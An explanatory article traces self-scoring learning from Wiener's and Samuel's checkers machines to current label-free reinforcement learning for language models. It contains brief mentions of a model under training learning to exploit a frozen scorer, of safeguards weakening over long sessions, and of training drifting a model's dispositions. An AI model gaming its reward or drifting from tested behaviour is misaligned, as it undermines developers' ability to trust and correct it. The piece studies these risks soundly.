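# Figures of merit for continuous self-evaluation, and the risk of harmful drift in systems that keep learning

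## What is a figure of merit, and what does continuous self-evaluation mean?

A figure of merit is a number that a system uses to rank its options or judge its own performance. A chess program, for example, computes one for each possible move. In self-evaluation, the system computes this number from its own outputs or internal state, without being given a correct answer or a human judgment. The self-evaluation is continuous if the system keeps doing this after release and lets the results change its later behaviour. The subject belongs to machine learning, in which programs improve from data instead of relying only on hand-written instructions. It matters for AI safety because developers test a system before release, and a system that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the one they tested.

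### Wiener's two scores

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living beings), used the term "figure of merit" for the score in a game-playing machine. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he treated a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by a rule. He defined such a machine as learning if there is a criterion of merit for its performance and adjustments to the rule tend to improve performance by that criterion. The definition does not require the machine to be conscious or the criterion to be wise.

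Wiener's example was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Ticktacktoe has a complete theory, so a player can follow the best policy. Nobody had such a theory for checkers or chess when Wiener wrote, so a machine needed rougher guidance. It usually helps to take pieces, avoid losing them, keep them free to move, and command many squares. The machine puts a number on each of these considerations and combines the numbers, by addition or in some more complicated way, into a figure of merit for each legal move. It then plays the move with the largest figure.

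With simple addition, the formula is

score = (w₁ × command) + (w₂ × mobility) + (w₃ × pieces),

where the three w's set the relative importance of each consideration. Wiener mentioned 9:4:4 as one possible weighting and 10:3:2 as another. Suppose that move A is worth 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, and that move B is worth 1, 2 and 2.

| Weighting | Score of move A | Score of move B | Move played |
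|---|---|---|---|
| 9:4:4 | 18 + 4 + 0 = 22 | 9 + 8 + 8 = 25 | B |
| 10:3:2 | 20 + 3 + 0 = 23 | 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 | A |

A machine that always keeps the weighting 9:4:4 will play B in this position every time. Wiener said that such a player gives the impression of a rigid chess personality, and that an opponent who has found its weak point once has found it permanently. His remedy was a second figure of merit to rate the weighting itself. The machine records its games, and after a game or a series it uses the results to rate the weighting that produced its play. If the record favours 10:3:2, the machine adopts that weighting and from then on plays A in the same position, under the same rules.

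*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) had already described this scheme, in which a machine stops from time to time to work out which weighting corresponds best to won games as opposed to lost or drawn ones. Wiener borrowed from Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes and classes of classes, calling a machine with a fixed policy one of the lowest logical type and a machine whose policy improves with learning one of the second. At a further level, a player might also judge how far back the record of games stays relevant, since old games lose their value as the theory of play develops. But Wiener thought it futile to look for the best policy at all levels at once.

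Wiener concluded in his 1964 book that because the machine never stops rating its weighting, it will "continually transform itself into a different machine". Its changes depend on the games it plays, and so partly on its opponents. He also drew a warning about human control from this.

The score of a move is the machine's own estimate, but the score of a weighting depends on wins and losses, which the machine cannot change by estimating differently. Wiener thought an objective criterion like this was essential. He wrote that a game-playing machine can take over any function that has a clear-cut, objective criterion of merit, and that in checkers a player may be unsure how to win but never whether somebody has won. His contrasting example was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts changes the rules during play. Nobody can learn a successful policy for that game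 because nothing counts as success. Full self-evaluation replaces wins and losses with another of the machine's own estimates, so the quality of that estimate becomes the central problem.

### From three constants to a language model

Most of the recent work concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to perform tasks such as answering questions, summarising and writing code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build them. A model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and together the weights determine what the model produces from a given input. They play the same role as Wiener's 9:4:4, except that a large model has billions of them and a person cannot read a single weight as the importance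 of mobility. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on an enormous body of examples, then refine the model in post-training. Any further training of an existing model on additional data is called fine-tuning.

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and two answers sampled for the same question can differ in their conclusions as well as their wording. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Training changes the model's weights, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

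In reinforcement learning, the figure of merit is the reward, a number that the training program assigns to each output. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. The reward can be as simple as 1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. The procedure resembles Wiener's rating of the weighting, but on a far larger scale and with the model's probabilities in place of the scores for individual moves.

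A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while people use it. Running a trained model to get an output is usually called inference, and ordinary inference does not change the weights.

### Where the score comes from

An external check is a verdict that the system does not produce and cannot alter, such as the result of a game or a comparison with a known answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on these checks. For example, a training program can run code that a model has written to test whether it works.

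Human approval is a different source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare outputs, and their preferences supply the reward. Whether a human judgement is an external check depends on what the person does. An examiner who works through a proof and finds the error is judging the proof, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up may be responding to a pleasant tone, which the system controls.

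With self-evaluation, the score comes from the model. Suppose a training program gives a model the same arithmetic problem eight times, and the model answers 42 five times, 36 twice and 40 once. The program can treat 42 as correct and reward the five samples that gave it. The majority answer is then a pseudo-label, an answer that the system treats as correct because its own procedure chose it, although nobody has established that it is right. The vote also depends on the weights that training changes, so the next vote comes from a slightly different model, whereas Wiener's checkers machine could revise its constants without changing which games it had won.

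Researchers often call such training "unsupervised". The word's older meaning in machine learning is finding structure in unlabelled data, with no reward involved. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for reinforcement learning whose reward does not rely on human effort to supply correct answers. The paper divides the methods into intrinsic ones, whose rewards come solely from the model, and external ones. One external method hides the next token of an ordinary document and rewards the model for predicting it. Checking the prediction requires only the document, so no person has to mark it.

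An external check can therefore be supervised or unsupervised. A set of problems with human-written answers is supervised, while a game that a computer scores by its rules is unsupervised because nobody has to label the moves. Human approval is always a form of supervision, even when the person giving it does not know the right answer. Self-evaluation is unsupervised in a stronger sense, because it uses no outside document or game and no human marker. He et al. explain that it is attractive because human supervision is expensive and reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or surpass expert level.

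A score from a second model is a borderline case. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) criticises self-computed rewards as self-referential and takes the reward from a model of a different family. The learner does not produce that score, and does not alter it if the second model stays frozen. But the score is still another model's assessment rather than a check against the facts, and the two models may share a mistake.

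### Where the learning is kept

Whatever the source of the score, its effects must be stored somewhere to change later behaviour. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning, which is learning that continues after release. The paper calls a single exchange a turn. A session is a series of turns that share one context window, the text the model can take into account at once.

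- Within a session, earlier turns stay in the context window and influence later replies. The effect disappears when the session ends.
- In stored memory, the system writes information to an external store and reads it back in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
- In the weights, experience after release changes the model's parameters, and the change persists across sessions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also give a formal description. If z is the system's internal state, its answer to an input x is a draw from the distribution p(· | z, x). The state can include the conversation so far, the stored memories and the weights. In a wholly frozen system z never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day, whereas in a system that learns, that distribution can change from one week to the next. They leave out new versions from the developer and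 one-off fine-tuning by a user, since neither is continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

A system can learn even if its model's weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 in several such systems. One kept the entire conversation in the context window, another gave the model a notepad to revise at each turn, and a third maintained a playbook of memories that it updated after each task. Self-evaluation can also work without changing the weights. An agent (a model with tools that pursues a goal over many steps) may judge its own attempt a success and save the method for next time.

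The places differ in the resources needed to update them. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), weights take the most. External memory is easy to write to and easier for people to interpret, but the system has to retrieve the right item when it needs it. The places also differ in how well they keep up with a changing world. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that prompt-based ones fitted new tasks quickly but overwrote earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but deteriorated when the reward was noisy. This is a serious limitation for a system that has to supply its own reward, because it will sometimes get the reward wrong.

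Not everyone accepts the lowest level as learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen language model reasoning over temporary context only draws inferences from that context, without any lasting update to the system. The disagreement is largely about the word "learning", since Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the adaptation ends with the session. But a session can be long enough for harm to occur. They note that current models already lose accuracy as a session goes on, and that the models' safeguards can weaken. Stored memory and changed weights could carry these effects into later sessions.

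### Ability and disposition

Continued learning can change what a system is able to do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). Skill at planning is a capability, while honesty, caution and readiness to refuse a request are propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as another propensity, the tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

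Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises it. For a propensity, θ stands for the strength of the tendency, and success requires it to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

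P(success) = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ)).

The factor A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 halfway between the limits. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too averse to risk takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both miss the best option even if they can calculate the averages. In their experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

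A learner can change in both respects at once, sometimes in ways its training was not meant to produce. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and loses some of its ability to reason about patient privacy. They also cite a real case from ordinary training, in which rewards for a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model more likely to mention goblins, a change that a mathematics test might not have detected.

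## How did Samuel's checkers program learn from its own scores?

Samuel's program used the results of games, but it made most of its changes during play, by comparing its own scores with one another. In its first series of tests, a game averaged 34 moves a side, and about 20 moves in each game led the program to alter its scoring. Its use of its own scores makes it an early working example of self-evaluation. Wiener instead describes the checkers machine as reviewing its finished games and rating its weighting by wins and losses.

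### Scoring and looking ahead

The program ran on an IBM 704 computer and judged each board position with a scoring polynomial, a weighted sum like Wiener's but with more terms:

score = piece advantage + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆.

Each x measures how far one side is ahead of the other in some feature of the position, and each coefficient c sets the importance of that feature. For total mobility, a side gets one point for every square it can move to. Samuel supplied 38 such terms, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. He based some loosely on the ideas of checkers experts and found others more or less by accident. The program had to work out which terms to use, how large their coefficients should be, and whether each feature helped or hurt the side that had it. It scored the piece advantage separately, by a rule that learning could not alter. This rule valued kings and ordinary pieces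 in the ratio three to two and favoured exchanges for the side that was ahead.

A position can score well and still be lost on the next capture, so the program looked ahead before choosing a move. It generated its legal moves, the opponent's replies and so on, usually at least three moves deep, and went further along any line in which a capture was pending. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest score and the opponent the lowest, a procedure called minimax. In one branch of Samuel's illustration, the four final positions have scores of +3, +7, +15 and −5. If the opponent makes the first of two replies, the program can choose between +3 and +7 and would take +7. If the opponent makes the second, the program can choose between +15 and −5 and would take +15. The opponent should therefore choose the first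 reply, so the branch is worth +7. The backed-up score of the current position is the number that reaches it in this way.

The simplest way to learn from backed-up scores was to store them, which Samuel called rote learning. If a position saved with a score from a three-move search turns up at the end of a later three-move search, the saved score extends that search to six moves. The scoring polynomial stays fixed. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program became a "better-than-average novice", good in the opening and at recognising won and lost endings but little improved in the middle game. Samuel estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least twenty times as many positions. He therefore tried a second method, learning by generalisation, in which the program changed the polynomial instead of storing positions.

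### How delta changed the coefficients

At each of its turns the program compared two numbers. One was the score it had saved for the position at its previous turn, and the other was the backed-up score of the position now in front of it. Samuel called the difference delta:

delta = backed-up score now − score saved earlier.

If delta is positive, the program probably scored the earlier position too low, and the terms that raised the score should have had more weight. If delta is negative, the program probably scored the position too high, or it has since chosen a bad move, and the terms that lowered the score should have had more weight.

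A simplified version of the program might have two adjustable terms, mobility and control of the centre, with coefficients of 8 and 2. The pieces are level. In the earlier position the program is 2 ahead on mobility and 3 behind in the centre, so the score is (8 × 2) + (2 × −3) = 10. One move and one reply later, the look-ahead gives a backed-up score of 18, so delta is 18 − 10 = +8. Mobility had raised the earlier score, in agreement with delta, while the centre had lowered it.

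The program did not change the coefficients directly. For each term it kept a correlation C, between −1 and 1, that recorded how well the sign of the term's contribution had matched the sign of delta. After each usable move it applied one of two rules:

- if the signs matched, new C = C + (1 − C)/N;
- if they did not, new C = C − (1 + C)/N.

N started at 16 and doubled in stages to a maximum of 256, so a single move counted for less as experience accumulated. The term with the largest correlation always received the maximum coefficient, which is 8 in this example. If the largest correlation was at least n times but less than n + 1 times another term's correlation, that other term's coefficient was the maximum divided by 2ⁿ. With N = 16 and starting correlations of 0.40 and 0.20, the update works out as follows.

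| Term | Old C | New C | Old coefficient | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.40 | 0.4375 | 8 | 8 |
| Centre | 0.20 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 |

The ratio of the correlations has risen from 2 to 3.5, so the ratio of the coefficients has risen from 4 to 8. The earlier position would now score 16 − 3 = 13, which is closer to 18.

The program reversed the sign of a term when its correlation was negative. It also doubled the correction to the correlations when a change in the pieces had contributed to delta, and quadrupled it when delta pointed to an almost certain win or loss. After every move it put a mark against the term with the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list took its place.

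### The circularity

Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this. The program needed a trustworthy measure of its performance, but, as he put it, "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial". In the example, the same coefficients produced both the 10 and the 18, so the 18 is not an external check. If the coefficients overrate mobility, the later score may overrate it too.

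Samuel got around the difficulty by having the program look ahead. The further ahead a program searches, the less the quality of its polynomial matters. Suppose a position scores well for mobility, but every line of play from it loses a piece. The search finds the loss, and the piece term lowers the backed-up score however much weight mobility has. Delta then contains information from the rules about legal moves and captures that the earlier score lacked. A search that reached the end of the game would need no polynomial. But the program usually searched only a few moves ahead, and when nothing decisive happened within those moves, it was correcting one estimate with another.

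Samuel aimed to make the score of the current position resemble the score of the position that play would probably lead to. He admitted in a footnote that a useless polynomial could meet this aim. If the program kept only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, every position would get the same score. Delta would then always be zero, so the program would make no corrections, even though its scores would be no help in choosing a move.

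### What held the program on course

Samuel guarded against this by using the piece-advantage term as an anchor, a part of the figure of merit that learning is not allowed to change. Because the number of pieces changes during a game, this term made the score less likely to settle into a mere count of squares. A combination of adjustable terms could still, in principle, cancel the fixed term.

The term also defined the program's goal. Samuel wrote that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and that with learning it could only get better at that game. Delta could not reveal the mistake, because the reversed term would affect both the earlier and the later score. The sign therefore had to be right from the start, so Samuel insisted that the experimenter set it, even though tests could have determined it.

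A second safeguard used game results. Samuel's early attempts to let the program generalise while it played both sides were relatively unsuccessful, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after each move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. A neutral part of the program then compared them. If Alpha had won or was ahead, Beta received Alpha's polynomial. If Beta had won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark, and after three the program set the coefficient of Alpha's leading term to zero.

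A win under the rules of checkers is an external check. But Samuel stopped many games after 70 moves, before either side had won, and had the final position judged instead, which is weaker evidence. Even a win under the rules showed only that Alpha could beat Beta, a recent version of itself.

Comparisons outside this pair were therefore important. Samuel could switch off learning and have Alpha follow a book game, a published record of play by masters. At each turn the program rated the legal moves, and then made the book's move whatever its own preference. If it rated L of the alternatives below the book's move and H above it, its agreement with the masters was

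(L − H)/(L + H).

For example, if six alternatives score below the book move and two score above it, the result is 0.5. Samuel had used the same measure to choose the fixed polynomial for rote learning, from candidates that scored between 0.2 and about 0.6. In the 1959 experiments on generalisation, he used the book games to test the program, not to train it, because he wanted to study learning and resisted giving the program expert knowledge of play.

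Alpha also played against people, who could notice faults that Beta shared. Finally, Samuel could manually return the program to an earlier state if the learning was clearly going wrong. He kept this power, although in 1960 he published a reply rejecting Wiener's warning about human control.

### Oscillation, traps and misplaced credit

One of the first faults came from comparing old scores with new ones. In the worked example, the change in coefficients raises the score of the same position from 10 to 13. If the program had later compared the saved 10 with the new 13, it would have treated the extra 3 points as evidence about the game and changed its coefficients again. In the early experiments, this made the coefficients oscillate. Samuel compared the effect to the instability of an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. To prevent it, he had the program score the position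 again after each correction, save the new score, and ignore small values of delta.

The program could also get stuck. Samuel pictured learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape, where each location is a set of coefficients and its height is the quality of play. On a lower peak, which he called a secondary maximum, every small change makes the play worse, even though a much better set of coefficients exists elsewhere. Samuel deliberately chose a drastic change, setting the leading coefficient to zero, to move the program off such a peak. The same change would have disrupted a polynomial whose scores were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning, and Samuel's experiments do not distinguish between these two problems.

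The program also assigned credit wrongly. When the opponent blundered, the delta was positive, and the program rewarded features of its own position that had not caused the gain. New terms rose to the top on too little evidence. Spectacular moves got credit instead of the quiet moves that had prepared them, because the quiet moves produced deltas too small to count. One lucky win was enough for Beta to adopt a bad polynomial.

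Samuel dealt with these faults one by one before his second series of tests. The program now made smaller corrections when delta was positive, and it brought in a new term every 32 moves instead of every eight. It also accumulated small deltas until their sum was significant. Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial only after Alpha had won a majority of games.

### The test games

The first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. Samuel reported the results in groups of seven.

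| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes at the top of the list of terms | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 and 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 and 1 | at least 8 | improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 and 2 | at least 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 and 5 | at least 4 | approaching a better-than-average player |

Alpha had its worst results in the last group, when its play was at its best, because Beta had been adopting Alpha's improvements and had become a harder opponent. The win rate between them was therefore a poor guide to how well either played. At least 20 terms held the largest coefficient at one time or another, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel concluded that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically.

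In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against a strict comparison with the first series, since Beta was now slower to adopt Alpha's polynomial, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the adoption procedure for some games. The coefficients became steadier. After 13 or 14 games the program had detected that many terms started with the wrong sign, and after 31 or 32 the main coefficients were beginning to settle. Twenty further games confirmed the general trend, but Samuel still thought the series too short to prove that the procedure was completely stable or that it would find the best coefficients.

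The resulting player played the middle game well and openings poorly. After 28 games it had still not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending that a program with stored positions could handle better. Samuel wanted to combine the two methods but saw that the stored scores would be out of date whenever the polynomial changed. He still reported that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

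### How strong the program became

The program soon had a better reputation than its play justified. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the foremost players in the United States. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of the later checkers program Chinook, found nothing in Nealey's tournament record to justify that description, according to an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Chinook's analysis indicated that the game was a draw until Nealey blundered, and that Samuel's program later made a mistake that should have let him escape defeat. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. According to Schaeffer, the program then lost all eight of its games in 1966 against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two players in that year's world championship match.

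Samuel gave a slightly different record in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). In a 1965 match against Hellman, the program lost four games by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. By either account, the program was well below championship level. The games against Hellman are also weak evidence about self-evaluation, because by then the coefficients came from about 150,000 positions in book games.

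Samuel had switched to book games because learning from the program's own scores improved play quickly but soon reached a plateau, which he blamed on the list of terms that people had supplied. Book games also removed the need to assign credit using delta, which he now called unreliable. The program could compare its preferred move with the master's, and it processed 300 to 600 moves a minute instead of about one. The master's moves replaced the program's own scores with an external check, though a fallible one, since a book may contain an error or recommend only one of several good moves.

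Book learning also had limits. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that even players below master level had learned to steer the later program into positions it played very badly. By then he thought that its gradual adjustment of weights worked more because the computer was fast than because the procedure had any merit.

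### From delta to self-play

The idea behind delta lasted much longer than the program. Sutton (1988) presented the first formal results for temporal-difference methods, which learn to predict by comparing successive predictions. These methods take their training examples from the sequence of events, so they need no special teacher. Tesauro cited Samuel's program as an early example of the approach.

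In a game, let V be the predicted chance of winning from a position, and let r be a reward of 1 for a win and 0 at every other time. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + V(next position) − V(current position),

with V set to 0 once the game is over. If V is a weighted sum, each weight changes by a small constant times δ times the value of its feature. Suppose the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after a move. The error is +0.1, and so far the program is only comparing its own estimates, as Samuel's did. If it then loses, the last error is 0 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. Samuel's rule had no separate reward for the result of the game. Here the result corrects the last prediction, and over many games the correction works its way back to earlier positions. A program that gave every position the same score would now keep making errors at the end of its games.

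Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned in this way by playing against itself, starting with small random weights. Its first games could last thousands of moves until one side won almost by accident, but the rules still determined the winner. After about 300,000 games it played roughly as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, and later versions came close to the best human players.

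When the rules of the game determine whether a program has done well, it can even learn the kind of term that Samuel had to fix by hand. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver described an experiment in which Beal and Smith had a chess program learn the values of the pieces through self-play. After about 2,000 games, its values were at least as good as the traditional 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

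## How do present-day models score their own answers?

Samuel's program could compare its estimate of a position with one made later in the game. A language model's answer has no later position to compare it with, so the training program needs another way to score it. It can count how often the model gives the same answer, measure the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, or ask the model to grade its own work. Some systems also have the model set itself exercises and use a computer program to check the results.

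### Agreement between samples

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) turns a vote among a model's own answers into a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models in this way on the questions of mathematics and science tests, without using the answer key. For each question, the training program samples N solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label. The reward is

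rᵢ = 1 if answer i matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if it does not.

In the earlier arithmetic example, the five samples that gave 42 score 1, while the two that gave 36 and the one that gave 40 score 0. The winning answer does not need more than half the votes; if the answers are scattered, one with two of the eight votes can win.

Majority voting assumes that correct solutions tend to arrive at the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.6. A vote among five samples is then right with probability 0.68. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.32, which is worse than a single sample. As the number of samples grows, these two probabilities approach 1 and 0. Taking more samples therefore identifies the model's most probable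 answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

Voting also takes a lot of computation. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per question for the vote and used 32 of them for training. Most of their models could generate up to 3,072 tokens per solution, so a single vote could take nearly 200,000 tokens. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, they went through the questions 80 times during training.

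Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. Numbers are, but two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves voting out of its programming experiments because it is hard to establish that two programs are equivalent without running them.

Some methods give minority answers partial credit or extend the vote to rephrased questions. EMPO, described by He and colleagues, groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. In the arithmetic example, 42 would earn 0.625, 36 would earn 0.25 and 40 would earn 0.125. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the model rephrase each question and then took a joint vote over answers to all the versions. It did this only for questions on which between 12.5% and 87.5% of the original samples agreed, to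 avoid those that were too easy or too hard. Rephrasing can expose a mistake caused by a question's wording, but it helps less with a misconception that the model applies to every wording. The pseudo-label is also in the model's prompt when it writes the new versions, so a wrong label could influence them.

### Confidence in the next token

A confidence score is calculated from the probabilities that the model already computes for every token. The idea is that a model spreads its probability over many tokens when it is unsure and concentrates it on a few when it is sure. The score doesn't require a vote or an extractable final answer, so it can be applied to essays as well as arithmetic problems.

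Two common measures are entropy and self-certainty. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V,

entropy = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V pⱼ).

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread across many tokens, so developers who want a model to give confident answers use negative entropy as the reward. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.

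Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. The self-certainty is −¼(ln 2.8 + 3 ln 0.4) = −¼(1.03 − 2.75) = 0.43. The table compares this distribution with two others and includes a simpler measure, the gap between the two largest probabilities.

| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy | Self-certainty | Gap between top two |
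|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.29, 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The first distribution is more confident than the second by all three measures. The third, which splits nearly all the probability among three words and gives almost none to the fourth, is less confident than the first by entropy but more confident by self-certainty. Self-certainty gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight in the average, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to words it would hardly ever choose, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of these.

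The Intuitor method uses self-certainty, averaged over all the tokens of an answer, as its only reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, chose this measure partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long answers than entropy-based measures. The model being trained scores its own answers, so the scorer changes with every update. They also tried using a frozen copy of the model as the scorer, but the model being trained soon learned to exploit it.

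Other methods reward low entropy. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, as in the table. Trajectory entropy uses only the probability p of the token the model produced, and its reward is the sum or average of ln p over the answer. With the first distribution in the table, the trajectory reward is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the model produces the likely word and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it produces one of the others. The token-entropy reward is −0.94 in either case, which is also the average trajectory reward over many samples. Summing favours short answers, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each give a sum of −3.6 and two such tokens give −0.7, while the average is −0.36 for both.

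Averaging can also hide a low probability at the one step that matters. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, its average ln p is −0.010. If the decisive digit instead has a probability of only 0.4, the average falls to −0.019. A few unusual turns of phrase could lower another answer's average by more than that.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for entropy rewards to be informative. The model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the kind of question it is being trained on. The survey attributes the reported gains to abilities the original model already had.

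### From a score to a change in the weights

A reward has no effect until the training program uses it to adjust the weights. Zuo and colleagues and the developers of Intuitor did this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a procedure that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older procedure, PPO, usually trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that memory by sampling a group of answers to the same question and comparing them with one another. The advantage of answer i is

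Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the arithmetic example, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each of the five samples that answered 42 has an advantage of +0.77, and each of the other three has −1.29. The program then changes the weights to make every token of those five solutions more probable and every token of the other three less probable, in proportion to the advantage. If the right answer was 36, the same update makes the two solutions that answered 36 less probable.

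A toy model with four adjustable numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary, shows how this works. Each word's probability is the exponential of its number divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The current probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model produces the first word and receives a positive advantage. The change that raises the log-probability of this word fastest adds to its number in proportion to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and subtracts from each of the others in proportion to 0.2. With a step size that makes the changes exactly +0.6 and −0.2, the new probabilities are about 0.60, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and the model's self-certainty rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The calculation does not depend on whether the word was right. A real update is much smaller and involves billions of weights.

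GRPO compares answers only within their group, so it ignores the absolute level of the score. Self-certainties of 20, 21 and 22 produce the same advantages as 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2, namely −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The most confident of several bad answers gets a positive advantage, however small its lead. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per question than other methods, since the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others in its group. Intuitor used seven solutions for each problem and Jin and colleagues used 16, so even a confidence score that takes almost no computation still requires generating a group of answers.

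Two restraints usually limit the size of the change. The program stops rewarding an increase or decrease in a token's probability once that change passes a set limit for the update. It can also subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. This penalty is a soft anchor, but it only measures distance from earlier behaviour, whereas Samuel's fixed piece-advantage term contained information about how to win. Intuitor's main experiments set the coefficient that controls the penalty's strength to 0.005, and Jin and colleagues set it to zero in theirs.

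### Grades in words

A model can also read its answer and write an evaluation of it. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, an approach that Yang and colleagues describe, the same model writes several responses to an instruction and then scores them. The training program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If four responses score 4, 2, 5 and 3, the third is used as the preferred response and the second is used as the rejected one.

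A standard way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −ln σ(β[d(preferred) − d(rejected)]), with d(y) = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model being trained, π_ref(y) is its probability under a frozen reference model, β is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for capability. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, but it does not depend on the size of the difference between their grades.

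Written grades can cover qualities with no single right answer, such as whether an explanation is clear. The model can also write an analysis before giving its grade. Grading requires generating at least one more piece of text for every response. The method depends on the grade reflecting the quality of the work and not its length, tone or resemblance to the model's own style. Because the same weights produce both the responses and the grades, training the model to write responses also changes how it grades them.

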